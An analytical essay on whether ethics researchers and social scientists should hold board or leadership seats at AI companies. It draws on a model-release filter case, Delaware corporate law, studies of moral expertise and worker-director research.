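# Ethics researchers in the governance and leadership of AI companies

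## The question, the people and the kinds of seat

Ethics researchers, or ethicists, study what is right, fair or owed to people, usually after training in philosophy, law or technology ethics. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) employ or consult some of them, along with some social scientists. People disagree over whether either group should also help run the companies, with votes on boards or places in the leadership. The dispute exists because some of the companies' decisions are about values, and engineering skill does not obviously qualify anyone to make those decisions.

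Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a good example. Fable 5 was the most capable model the San Francisco company had yet offered to the general public. The underlying model had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for Anthropic's scientists, but by the company's account it could also give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore released it with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and divert the risky ones to a weaker model, and set them so broadly that they caught almost every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because one misuse could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise filter would have kept the model from everyone for weeks or months. The August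 update cut the diversions by about 85%, but requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

A broad filter hinders biologists and perhaps harms patients waiting for a drug. A narrow one would leave other people more exposed to an attack, and most of the victims may never have used the product.

Some of this is a technical problem. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may both need to grow the same pathogen, so how well can a classifier tell them apart, and how long will it hold out against people trying to trick it? Other parts are empirical: how many capable attackers exist, how much the model adds to what they could find elsewhere, what doctors do when the filter turns them away. A small piece of arithmetic shows what remains. Let *p* be the chance that answering a given request leads to an attack, *H* the harm of that attack, and *B* the benefit, in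 every other case, of getting Fable's answer instead of the weaker model's. Judged by expected value, diverting the request is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If *p* is one in ten million, *H* has to be about ten million times *B* before diversion is worthwhile. Engineers can estimate *p* more precisely by sorting requests into finer categories, and empirical researchers can estimate how many people would die or how much work the filter delays. But how to weigh deaths (*H*) against saved time and possibly a treatment some years later (*B*) is a moral question that measurement can't settle. Whether it is acceptable at all to weigh gains for users against risks to people who never agreed to bear them is also a moral question, and a person who thinks it is not will reject the formula as well as the numbers. Anthropic says that experts inside and outside the company commented on the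 revised filter rules, but it does not say what they were experts in.

### Ethicists, social scientists and safety researchers

Social scientists, such as sociologists, psychologists, economists and anthropologists, study people and institutions empirically. They could find out how a broad filter affects a hospital laboratory's work. An ethics researcher would ask how to weigh that finding and what the company owes to those who lose out. AI safety researchers try to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with very capable systems. They would build the filter, try to get past it, or test how much the model helps a would-be attacker. The research field of AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability, rights and the social effects of AI, and many people in it are not philosophers.

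The groups overlap a good deal. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and sorted them by main area: 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical (psychology, human-computer interaction, social science), 25 in governance (policy, law, economics) and 10 normative (philosophy and ethical theory). Seventy-seven identified with more than one area. That figure probably overstates the overlap in the wider field, because the survey recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the disciplines together, and only seven respondents worked in industry. Even in this sample, the technical researchers collaborated least with the others.

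Philosophers have been part of AI safety since it began. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk that advanced AI poses to human survival before others built a technical research programme around it. A philosopher who works out what goals an AI system should have, or when it should defer to its operators, is doing both ethics and safety research.

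Most published safety work now looks different from that. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling made up 60% of safety papers in 2025, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, had shrunk to 0.6%. The word "ethics" covers just as wide a range. Almost half the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, concern privacy, while those at specialist ethics conferences range across governance, participation and accountability. A company that announces an "ethics expert" might therefore mean a data protection specialist or a moral philosopher, and the two would contribute very different things to the decision about Fable 5.

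### What a board does and what directors owe

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the direction of a board of directors. The board selects and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, who, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, hire and manage everyone else. The board also sets long-term strategy and must approve major transactions, but it does not run the company from day to day. Whether it considers a particular model launch depends largely on how much the directors have delegated.

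*The Delaware Way*, an explanation on the state's website, sets out two duties that directors owe the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's best interests and not their own. It also bars them from breaking the law for profit and requires a good-faith effort to see that the company complies with regulation. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and to critically read what management gives them, though courts intervene only over gross negligence. If most directors have no conflict of interest and the board acts carefully and in good faith, the "business judgment rule" stops a court from second-guessing the decision, even if it turns out badly.

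Under these rules, a director who wants to hold back a model to protect people outside the company does best to cite the company's own interests, such as the risk of lost trust or a weaker business in ten years' time. Such reasons are fairly easy to give because courts defer to directors. Scholars disagree about whether directors may also pursue the public's interest for its own sake.

A public benefit corporation removes much of that doubt. It is a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code requires its board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors of such a company could delay a model to protect people who will never buy it, without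 having to argue that the delay would be profitable.

They could also release it. The statute attaches no weights to the three interests. Directors meet their duty to the company and its stockholders if their balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The statute creates no duty to the people affected. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $1 trillion, the threshold would be $20 billion of stock. Listing the company would therefore allow many more stockholders to sue, but a biologist or patient who owned too few shares still could not. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require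 publication.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on July 29, 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a financing deal that would raise two investors' stake in a private company from about 25% to nearly 85%. Stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated it. The court held that directors of public benefit corporations cannot aim only for the best value for stockholders, applied the statute's protection for informed and disinterested decisions, and dismissed the claims. Simmerman, who also helped to design Anthropic's governance, and her co-authors read the ruling as giving these boards significant flexibility. That seems right, but the plaintiffs' complaint was mainly about money, so the court did not have to judge a board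 accused of giving the public too little.

Anthropic and its rival OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reported that experts think the company has wide leeway to decide how it measures its benefit to society. The public benefit corporations that are already listed are far smaller.

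This leeway is the best reason to care who the directors are. If the law requires a balance but sets no weights, and courts accept nearly any informed and disinterested decision, then the directors must set the weights themselves. This assumes that the board is free to act on its judgement, which is open to doubt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from profit-minded shareholders but not from employees and large technology partners who also stand to gain from profits. A thoughtful director with a vote may still find that the company depends on the people who oppose the director's decision.

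### Four kinds of seat

"A seat at the table" can mean four quite different positions.

| Seat | Who appoints | Who can remove | What information arrives | Can the holder stop a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on a governing body (here, a board) | Stockholders; remaining directors usually fill vacancies | Stockholders | Board papers, plus a legal right to examine company records | Only with enough other votes |
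| Outside adviser | Usually the board or management | Usually the same people, on the terms of a contract or charter | What the company agrees to share | Only if a contract or charter makes the advice binding |
| Executive | The board, or whoever the bylaws name | The board or a superior | Whatever the job covers | Yes, within delegated powers, unless a superior or the board overrules |
| Embedded ethicist | A manager | A manager | Close knowledge of assigned projects | Only where a procedure requires the ethicist's approval |

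The director's position is the best protected. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that the rest of the board cannot dismiss a director. Stockholders can, but they normally need cause if the company elects its board in staggered classes. A director can also ask a court to order the company to open its records, and under the Delaware Code the company must prove that the director's purpose is improper if it wants to refuse. However, a lone director has no veto. When all seven members of a board are present, four votes carry a decision. A charter can change this. If it requires five votes to release a new class of model, any three directors can block the release. It can also give some directors more than one vote, or let a particular class of stock elect certain directors. A trust that holds such stock is also a governing body, but its trustees vote on who becomes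 a director rather than on the model itself.

Companies sometimes blur the line between directors and advisers. In Delaware, only directors can sit on a board committee that exercises the board's powers, so an outside philosopher who joins an "ethics committee" is an adviser, whatever the title suggests. Company law gives an adviser no vote and no general right to see records. A board's powers are set by statute, but an advisory body's depend on its mandate, the written statement the company adopts for it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five things to settle: the body's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources.

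Advice can still have some legal effect. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen adviser, on matters they reasonably believe are within that person's "professional or expert competence". This clearly covers a toxicologist's estimate of a lethal dose, but it is much less clear whether it covers an ethicist's judgement about acceptable risk, because people dispute whether moral expertise exists.

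Executives and embedded ethicists work inside the company hierarchy. An executive with authority over launches can delay one without winning a majority vote, but keeps that authority only as long as the board and the chief executive allow. The embedded ethicist usually has the least formal power but may see the most. For example, staff wrote and revised the document that sets the rules for Fable 5's biology filter, which describes the harmless uses in detail. Whoever drafts such a document settles thousands of small cases that directors will never hear about, but does not decide whether the company should build the model.

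### Who, when and under which frame

The launch of Fable 5 raises three questions, one of which is who should have a seat. Delaware law lets a charter or bylaws set qualifications for directors, so a company could reserve a board seat for an ethics researcher, a social scientist or someone who speaks for the people affected by a system, whether or not they use it. A philosopher who has studied risk for twenty years would have a claim based on expertise, while a patient waiting for a drug would have a claim as someone affected.

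When ethicists join also matters. One who joined in August could argue about what the filter should block. One who joined before June could have asked whether to release the model, and one who was there before training began could have asked whether to give it those abilities.

The remaining question is whether to call the work ethics or safety. If the biology filter is a safety problem, it is about stopping an attack, and the natural people to consult are biosecurity specialists and engineers. Calling it an ethics problem also raises the question of who gets access to a powerful research tool, which changes who is qualified to advise on it.

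## What ethicists and social scientists would bring to a board

The usual case for giving ethics researchers seats on boards rests on their expertise. A company that handles dangerous chemicals wants a chemist among its decision makers, so a company that keeps making moral decisions should presumably want an ethicist. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Some decisions of governing bodies contain moral questions that technical knowledge does not settle.
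2. Ethics researchers are better equipped than other likely directors to answer those questions.
3. A seat on the governing body is the right way to use that ability.

Conclusion: AI companies should give ethics researchers seats on their governing bodies.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Fable 5's biology filter, for example, involves weighing delayed treatments against a possible attack. Premise 2 is far more contentious, and philosophers were arguing about it long before AI companies existed. Premise 3 depends on what ethicists turn out to be good at.

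### Whether moral experts exist

In *Moral Experts* (1972), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer attacked the view, then standard in his profession, that philosophy gave its practitioners no special knowledge of right and wrong. C. D. Broad had written that moral philosophers possess "no special information not available to the general public". Gilbert Ryle had argued that knowing the difference between right and wrong involves caring about it, so it is not really a kind of knowledge, and an honest man is not an expert at anything.

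Singer replied that honesty is often simple but that conflicts between values are not. Someone overpaid by a wealthy man might have to choose between telling him and giving the money to famine relief. Wanting to do right does not settle that choice, and many well-meaning people in history have gone badly wrong. If a society's moral code were perfect and undisputed, a good person could simply follow it. Otherwise, they have to gather facts, decide which ones matter, combine them with a moral position, and correct for their own bias. Someone who wonders whether to eat meat needs to know how much animals suffer, how farms treat them and how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and must also allow for their own liking for meat. Singer therefore expected a person who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time to collect information and think, to reach a soundly based conclusion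 more often than someone without those advantages.

The claim is comparative and fairly modest. It also depends partly on information and time, which have nothing to do with philosophy. An ethicist who has never seen a model's test results lacks the information, and a director who gets the board papers a few days before the meeting lacks the time.

The argument also has a gap, because long familiarity with moral arguments might make someone fluent in them without making their judgements more accurate. Practice improves judgement most reliably when people learn that they were wrong. A chess player who misjudges a position loses the game, and a surgeon usually finds out whether the patient recovered, but a philosopher can defend a mistaken view about animal suffering for forty years without anything correcting it.

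Philosophers have nevertheless moved towards Singer's view. In a lecture at Oxford, Singer (2024) described a "startling change in moral philosophy" since he arrived there as a graduate student in 1969. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they disagree about what it consists of. Philosophers have an interest in believing this, so the survey is better evidence of how they see their profession than of how much moral expertise they have.

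The best-known recent case against treating moral philosophers as moral experts is David Archard's *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011). Archard argues that modern moral philosophers ultimately base their theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by, so they cannot claim privileged access to it. He allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise, because only they can fully develop a set of moral judgements from that starting point. But even then, he argues, they should not want other people to defer to them, since deference conflicts with personal autonomy and with democracy. He rejects four other common reasons for scepticism: that moral philosophers disagree too much, that nobody has a clear way to identify the experts, that morality is not objective enough for expertise, and that ordinary people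 do not follow the experts' advice.

Archard's point about common sense seems to prove less than he wants. Companies need accountants even though everyone can count. Common sense includes a precept against killing people for money, but none about a one in ten million chance of helping a mass killer, and Archard concedes that developing the shared precepts that far is work for philosophers. His objection to deference is stronger. It counts against a board that treats the ethicist's opinion as settling the matter, though it does not rule out an ethicist who has one vote in seven and whom nobody has to obey.

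One of the reasons Archard rejects also deserves more weight inside a company. Whoever appoints the ethicist can pick one whose conclusions they already like, and no examination would reveal that they had done so. A company can hire a compliant toxicologist too, but other laboratories can repeat the tests.

### How ethicists judge and behave

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order, and found that the order affected all the groups' answers by a similar amount. If ethicists are better at answering moral questions, their answers should at least not depend on the order of the questions.

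The philosophers may have answered too quickly, or known too little about those dilemmas. To test this, the same researchers ran a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. In one dilemma, a bystander can save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can save the five by pushing someone into the boxcar's path or dropping them there through a trapdoor. People usually think pushing is worse than switching, but if they judge pushing first, many then rate switching the same. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when switching came first and 56% when it came second. Among all the other philosophers, the shift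 was from 42% to 52%. The comparison included only 99 ethics specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that specialising in ethics makes philosophers less susceptible to the order of the cases.

Wording mattered even more. Participants read about a disaster that would kill, say, 800 people, and chose between saving 200 for certain and a one in four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved. Among other participants, 83% and 43% did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to reflect, asked them to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long but were just as easily swayed. People who already knew the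 dilemmas, claimed expertise on them or had a stable opinion beforehand were no less swayed.

A later preregistered experiment produced slightly more favorable results for philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. By a strict standard, only the wording of the disaster case changed the philosophers' answers, while laypeople also changed theirs when a question mentioned a death instead of the lives it would save. Overall, however, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Wiegmann accepts that the philosophers' one advantage might disappear after correcting for the number of tests. Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody can tell without experiments which biases philosophers escape.

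These were online questionnaires, and the typical participant in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study spent between about half a minute and a minute and a half on each case. A board can take weeks, and its members can challenge each other, so the experiments do not show how an ethicist would vote after a long argument. But they show that philosophical training gives little protection against the influence of wording, and boards regularly decide on choices that managers have worded. A company worried about this could give its directors every estimate in both forms, as deaths and as lives saved. That would cost almost nothing and would probably do more good than appointing a philosopher in the hope that one person will notice the effect of the wording.

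Ethicists might still be worth having if they were unusually likely to do the right thing. In *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust bring together 18 measures of professors' behavior, including voting records, unpaid conference fees, litter left in meeting rooms and replies to emails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists answered 62% of the emails, other philosophers 59% and professors in other fields 58%. Ethics books were more likely to be missing from academic libraries than other philosophy books. Across 17 of the measures combined, the researchers counted a breach of some norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations of ethicists and 21.1% of 9,568 observations of other philosophers.

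Ethicists held stricter views on eating meat than other professors in a survey answered by 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. Of the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* describes a replication in German-speaking countries that also found stricter attitudes but ordinary behaviour, though it argues that such studies cannot settle whether ethicists are more ethical.

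The objection is a good one in the case of a board. A doctor who smokes can still diagnose lung disease, and an ethicist who ignores student emails may still spot a flaw in a release policy. Character matters more when a director has to vote against the chief executive, but returning library books is a weak test of that kind of courage. Schwitzgebel and Rust say they have not examined whether ethicists are more likely to resist authority. Until someone does, a company has no reason to expect more courage from an ethicist than from anyone else.

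### Skill with arguments and authority over conclusions

The evidence for ethicists looks stronger on their skill in analysing arguments than on the reliability of their conclusions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier work in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. Equally skilled philosophers can still disagree about what to do. For example, two may both notice that a release policy treats harm to users differently from harm to bystanders, but disagree about whether the difference is justified.

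In his account of public philosophy, *How moral philosophers can help society*, Kian Mintz-Woo (2025) argues that philosophers can set out the theoretical advantages and disadvantages of moral views so that other people can make a better-informed choice among them. People will still disagree about how much weight each disadvantage deserves. An ethicist could, for example, tell a board that a policy of minimising total deaths commits the company to accepting a small number of deaths among its own users if the product saves more people elsewhere. The directors would then have to decide whether to accept that consequence.

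So premise 2 is plausible if it means that ethicists are better at finding moral questions, drawing distinctions and working out what an answer implies, but it has much less support if it means that their final verdicts are more likely to be right. The plausible version makes premise 3 harder to defend, because ethicists can provide analysis in a report without having a vote.

### Choosing values when people disagree

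In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, divides the problem of alignment, making AI act in line with human values, into two parts. The technical part is how to get a system to follow a given set of values reliably, and the normative part is which values to give it.

Gabriel doubts that engineers can fully separate the technical work from the choice of values, solving the first now and adding the second later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. This is closer to utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much happiness as possible, than to theories of rights, which forbid doing certain things to a person whatever the total. A choice of training method may therefore favour some moral theories before anyone has discussed them. Rights have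 become easier to state since 2020, because language models can work from principles written in ordinary prose, but a model still has to follow those principles after training.

Gabriel argues that engineers also cannot avoid the normative questions by having the system learn values from people's behaviour. They would still have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, whether the data should include sociopaths, and, if it should learn from a moral expert, who that is. What people do or believe cannot settle what they ought to do, since they could all be mistaken.

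This strongly supports premise 1, but Gabriel does not conclude that a philosopher should be in charge. People hold conflicting moral views, many of them reasonable, so even a philosopher who had found the true theory could not simply impose it on everyone else. The task is to find principles that people can endorse despite their disagreements, through a process they can accept as fair. He considers three approaches: looking for principles, such as human rights, that different moral traditions already share; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society; and combining people's actual views, for instance by voting.

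Under this argument, an ethicist would be useful on a board for examining the procedures for choosing values, not for announcing which values are correct. Different procedures can give different results. In a vote, a large majority of healthy users might accept a model that gives poor advice on a rare disease. People who did not know whether they had the disease would probably be more careful. Political philosophers have studied such differences for decades, and most engineers and investors have not. This knowledge makes philosophers useful advisers on the design, but it does not entitle them to the final say, because choosing between procedures is also a moral decision on which reasonable people differ. Running a fair procedure also requires someone who knows how to sample a population and word a question, which is closer to a social scientist's job.

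### The separate case for social scientists

Social scientists can make their case without claiming any moral expertise. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, set it out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers ask people which of two answers or actions is better and train a system on the replies. People have biases, lack knowledge and respond differently to different wordings, and all of this affects what the system learns. A better algorithm does not fix bad answers, and finding out how good the answers are requires experiments on people.

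Irving and Askell's main example is a method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person judges which was more truthful and useful, and both systems train to win. The hope is that honesty will win because an opponent can expose a lie. Debate could produce correct answers that good judges would never have found alone, but with poor judges it would train systems to exploit human weaknesses. Irving and Askell suspected that the outcome depends on whether judging ability passes some threshold, and did not know whether people are above it.

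AI systems could not hold such debates in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in all the roles. In one prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and one of them lied about it. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel, the only evidence that had to be true. The honest player usually won in informal games, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result, partly because a judge could catch the liar by demanding many details quickly. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert had no way of noticing the misunderstanding. In the next debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side. Two informal games prove little about debate, but they show the kind of problem an experimental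 psychologist would look for and a machine-learning researcher might miss.

Irving and Askell announced alongside the article that OpenAI was hiring full-time social science researchers, but fewer jobs followed than the article's title suggested. *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, by a cognitive scientist who had spent several years looking for such a role, puts the number of openings at perhaps zero to two a year. Employers wanted people with doctorates who could program, run large experiments and work with machine-learning teams, which excludes most sociologists and anthropologists. One applicant to DeepMind reported early questions about neural networks and coding, and none about research on people. The post is now several years old and reflects one person's search, but it fits the later evidence.

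Bo and colleagues followed their 2026 survey of 93 researchers with interviews of 17 people: six technical, five sociotechnical, four in governance and two normative. They asked how often researchers collect data directly from people, how useful they find it and what stops them. Respondents valued this work more than they practised it. When judging how to study the same risks, technical researchers preferred it less strongly than sociotechnical researchers did. Some interviewees admitted that they knew little about qualitative methods.

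The largest barriers were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3, lack of participants at 1.8 and lack of collaborators at 1.7. After losing a grant, one interviewee dropped a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000. Supervisors steered some students away from research on people. Interviewees said that companies and non-profits often have no formal ethics review for such research, and that some experiments are too badly designed to answer their research questions.

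The interview volunteers were probably already sympathetic to this kind of research, and only one of the 17 worked in industry, so the findings apply more to universities than to AI companies. Still, a large AI company has the money, staff time and access to users that a university usually lacks. Bo and colleagues recommend requiring advisory boards to include different disciplines and methods. They also warn against "human-washing", by which they mean adding a few human participants to make weak research look sound.

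A social scientist on a governing body could ask how many people had tried the product before launch, who they were and what happened to them afterwards. But most of the work Irving and Askell describe happens in a laboratory, and a research director with a budget could do more to support it than a board member. Gabriel's limit also applies to social scientists. If 70% of users say they would accept a risk, that does not show that imposing it is acceptable.

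### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that answers questions about medical symptoms, and expects 50 million such conversations a month. Physicians read 20,000 test conversations and find four in which the assistant wrongly tells someone with an emergency to stay at home. Social scientists cannot ethically give that advice to real patients, so they work from invented cases and interviews, and estimate that one in 20 people who receive such an answer will follow it and suffer serious harm. The estimated harm rate per conversation is

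(4 ÷ 20,000) × (1 ÷ 20) = 1 in 100,000,

or 500 people a month. The company's policy allows release only if the rate is at most 1 in 200,000, which would be 250 people a month. On these figures the assistant should wait.

But four dangerous answers are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the one in 20 is exactly right, a standard 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from about 1 in 370,000 to 1 in 39,000, and the limit falls inside that range. Statisticians can calculate how many more tests would narrow the range. But it is a moral question whether the company should have to show that the assistant is safe enough before release, or someone should have to show that it is too dangerous.

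Suppose the social scientists also estimate that the assistant will persuade 1,000 people a month to seek urgent care they would otherwise have put off, sparing each of them a comparable harm. A director who looks only at totals will want to release it immediately. Another may think a company is responsible for the people its product injures in a way that it isn't for people it fails to help.

| Number | Who can inform it | Who has no special claim to set it |
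|---|---|---|
| Four dangerous answers in 20,000 tests | Engineers who build the tests; physicians who mark the answers | Ethicists |
| One in 20 people harmed after a dangerous answer | Social scientists; physicians | Engineers and ethicists |
| 1,000 people a month who seek care sooner | Social scientists; physicians | Engineers and ethicists |
| 95% confidence | Statisticians, on what more certainty would cost; ethicists, on who suffers from each kind of error | All of them |
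| Limit of 1 in 200,000 | Ethicists, on what the limit implies; social scientists, on what patients say they would accept; physicians, on the risks of existing services | All of them |

An ethicist could greatly improve the board's discussion of the limit but would not be entitled to choose it. They could point out that because the limit applies to each conversation, the harm it permits grows with use. At 200 million conversations a month, it would allow 1,000 people a month to be seriously harmed. The company may also have set a stricter limit for another product, and the directors should be able to explain the difference. The people harmed may mostly be those who cannot afford a doctor, who might also have the most to gain from the product. Two careful directors could hear all this and still choose different limits without either making a mistake that an expert could identify.

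A slide could describe the same limit as "up to 250 people seriously harmed every month" or as "99.9995% of conversations cause no serious harm." Experiments on framing have found that such differences in wording can change people's judgments, so the ethicist should see both versions.

### Whether advice would do as well

If an ethicist's main contribution is analysis, the company could commission it. For the medical assistant, it could ask three ethicists with different outlooks to write about the limit, and publish their disagreement. A single ethicist on the board would bring one outlook and spend much of each meeting on accounts, financing and executive pay, where training in moral philosophy is little help. Directors also owe duties to the company, while an independent adviser can concentrate on what the company owes to patients.

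But commissioned advice depends on someone realising there is a question to ask. If the slide on the medical assistant reads "harm rate within tolerance", the directors may take the tolerance for an engineering standard and never call an ethicist. An ethicist on the board would see the slide anyway, could ask who chose the tolerance, and would have a legal right to look at the records behind it. Being able to talk with the other directors matters too. Irving and Askell's first expert debate went wrong because the expert could not tell what the judge had misunderstood, and a written report to a busy board can fail in the same way.

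These advantages come from attending board meetings and reading the papers, neither of which requires a vote. A company could give a standing adviser every board paper, the right to attend meetings and add items to the agenda, and a fixed term that management could not cut short. The adviser could then meet Singer's two practical conditions, information and time, more easily than a part-time director with a full agenda. An embedded ethicist with good access to the board might meet them even better.

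The adviser could not help stop a release if the directors understood the moral objection and still wanted to go ahead, because more analysis would not change their minds. An ethicist with a vote might change the result, but skill in explaining the objection is a weak reason to give them one when the other directors already understand it. A better reason would have to rest on something other than expertise, such as a claim to speak for the patients who would bear the harm.

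## Expertise or representation as the ground for a seat

People can claim a seat because they know something relevant to a decision, because the decision affects them, or because a public chose them to make it. In a dispute over a chemical plant, the toxicologist has expertise about the fumes, the family next door is exposed to them, and the mayor was elected. An ethics researcher on an AI company's board is in the toxicologist's position. Training in moral philosophy may help with the arguments, but it does not put the researcher in the position of a patient who depends on an AI medical assistant, and those patients did not elect the researcher to represent them.

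Ethicists can still end up standing in for the people outside. A company with a philosopher on its board can tell critics that someone there looks after the public, and a philosopher who has asked about the public at every meeting for three years may start to believe it. Critics of this arrangement can argue as follows:

1. If a company imposes serious risks on people, someone who answers to those people should take part in the decision.
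2. A person answers to others only if they can appoint, remove or sue that person, or if an authority can do so for them.
3. The people who bear the risks of an AI system can do none of this to an ethicist on the board, and no authority does it for them.

Conclusion: The ethicist does not meet the requirement in premise 1, however good their judgement is.

Premise 3 holds under Delaware law, since even the directors of a public benefit corporation answer only to stockholders. Premise 2 allows for guardians, whom a court can dismiss for neglect even though the children did not choose them. Premise 1 is easier to dispute. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians without consulting them, and most people accept this because an elected government writes the traffic laws. An AI company could make the same argument about its regulators, but the strength of that argument depends on the quality of the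 regulation.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies equally to the board's engineers and investors, whom the public did not choose either. So it does little to justify choosing another investor over an ethicist, though it is a good reason not to count the ethicist as the public's representative.

### Who else has a claim

Employees know the products and are often the first to see a problem. At AI companies, many also stand to gain when profits rise, which weakens their claim to speak for anyone else. But they do not always follow that interest. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown.

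Users know where a product fails them, but what suits them may endanger others, as with the biologists who wanted a narrower filter on Fable 5. Users can also usually stop using the product, while the people around them often can't escape its effects and so have a stronger claim to a say. Those people are also the hardest group to seat, because who is affected depends on what the board is deciding, and the membership would have to change with the agenda. Schuett and colleagues add that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most, many of them in historically marginalised communities.

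Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is a prominent supporter of the general public's claim to a seat. In December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Bengio told the Guardian that companies developing powerful AI must have independent directors "representing the interests of society", as Milmo (2023) reported in *'Guardrails are missing' AI firms need democratic oversight, says top expert*. He wanted board members who could see what was going on and act differently from regulators. This is a sensible reason for a seat inside the company, since a director can learn of a plan while there is still time to change it.

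The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies* objects that members of the public would disrupt a board of executives and experts, and might seem a nuisance to the other directors before they did any visible good. It nonetheless argues that boards should be as representative as possible. A larger difficulty is who would appoint these directors. Directors picked by the public would have a ground for their seats that no expert has, but a respected professor picked by the company to represent society would be in the same position as the ethicist.

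### What worker directors have changed

Employees have sat on company boards for decades in much of Europe, under a system called codetermination. In Germany, a supervisory board appoints and monitors a company's executives. Workers elect a third of this board in firms with 500 to 2,000 employees and half of it in larger firms, where shareholders have the deciding vote in a tie (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*).

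A change in German law allowed economists to measure the effect of worker directors. Until August 1994, nearly all stock corporations, even small ones, had to give workers a third of board seats. After that, new corporations had to do so only if they had more than 500 employees, but existing ones remained bound by the old rule. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared firms incorporated in the two years before the change with those incorporated in the two years after. Firms with worker directors paid an estimated 0.4% to 2.3% more, which is too little to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a difference above about 4%. These firms also produced 2% to 8% more value per worker and had, if anything, more capital, although some economists had predicted that workers would consume the firm's assets and frighten off investors.

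Finland introduced worker representation in 1991 for firms with at least 150 employees. Wages there rose slightly and productivity rose more. However, Finnish firms and workers negotiate the form of representation and often settle for sharing information. A study of large French firms after a 2015 reform found similar results despite more hostile labour relations. Across 14 European democracies, ten major reforms had no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or labour's share of income, but these national estimates are much less precise.

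Jäger and Schoefer give three likely reasons for the small effects. Worker directors are nearly always a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. Many European workplaces already consult their staff informally. And unions, labour law and industry-wide bargaining may already deal with much of what worker directors would otherwise take up.

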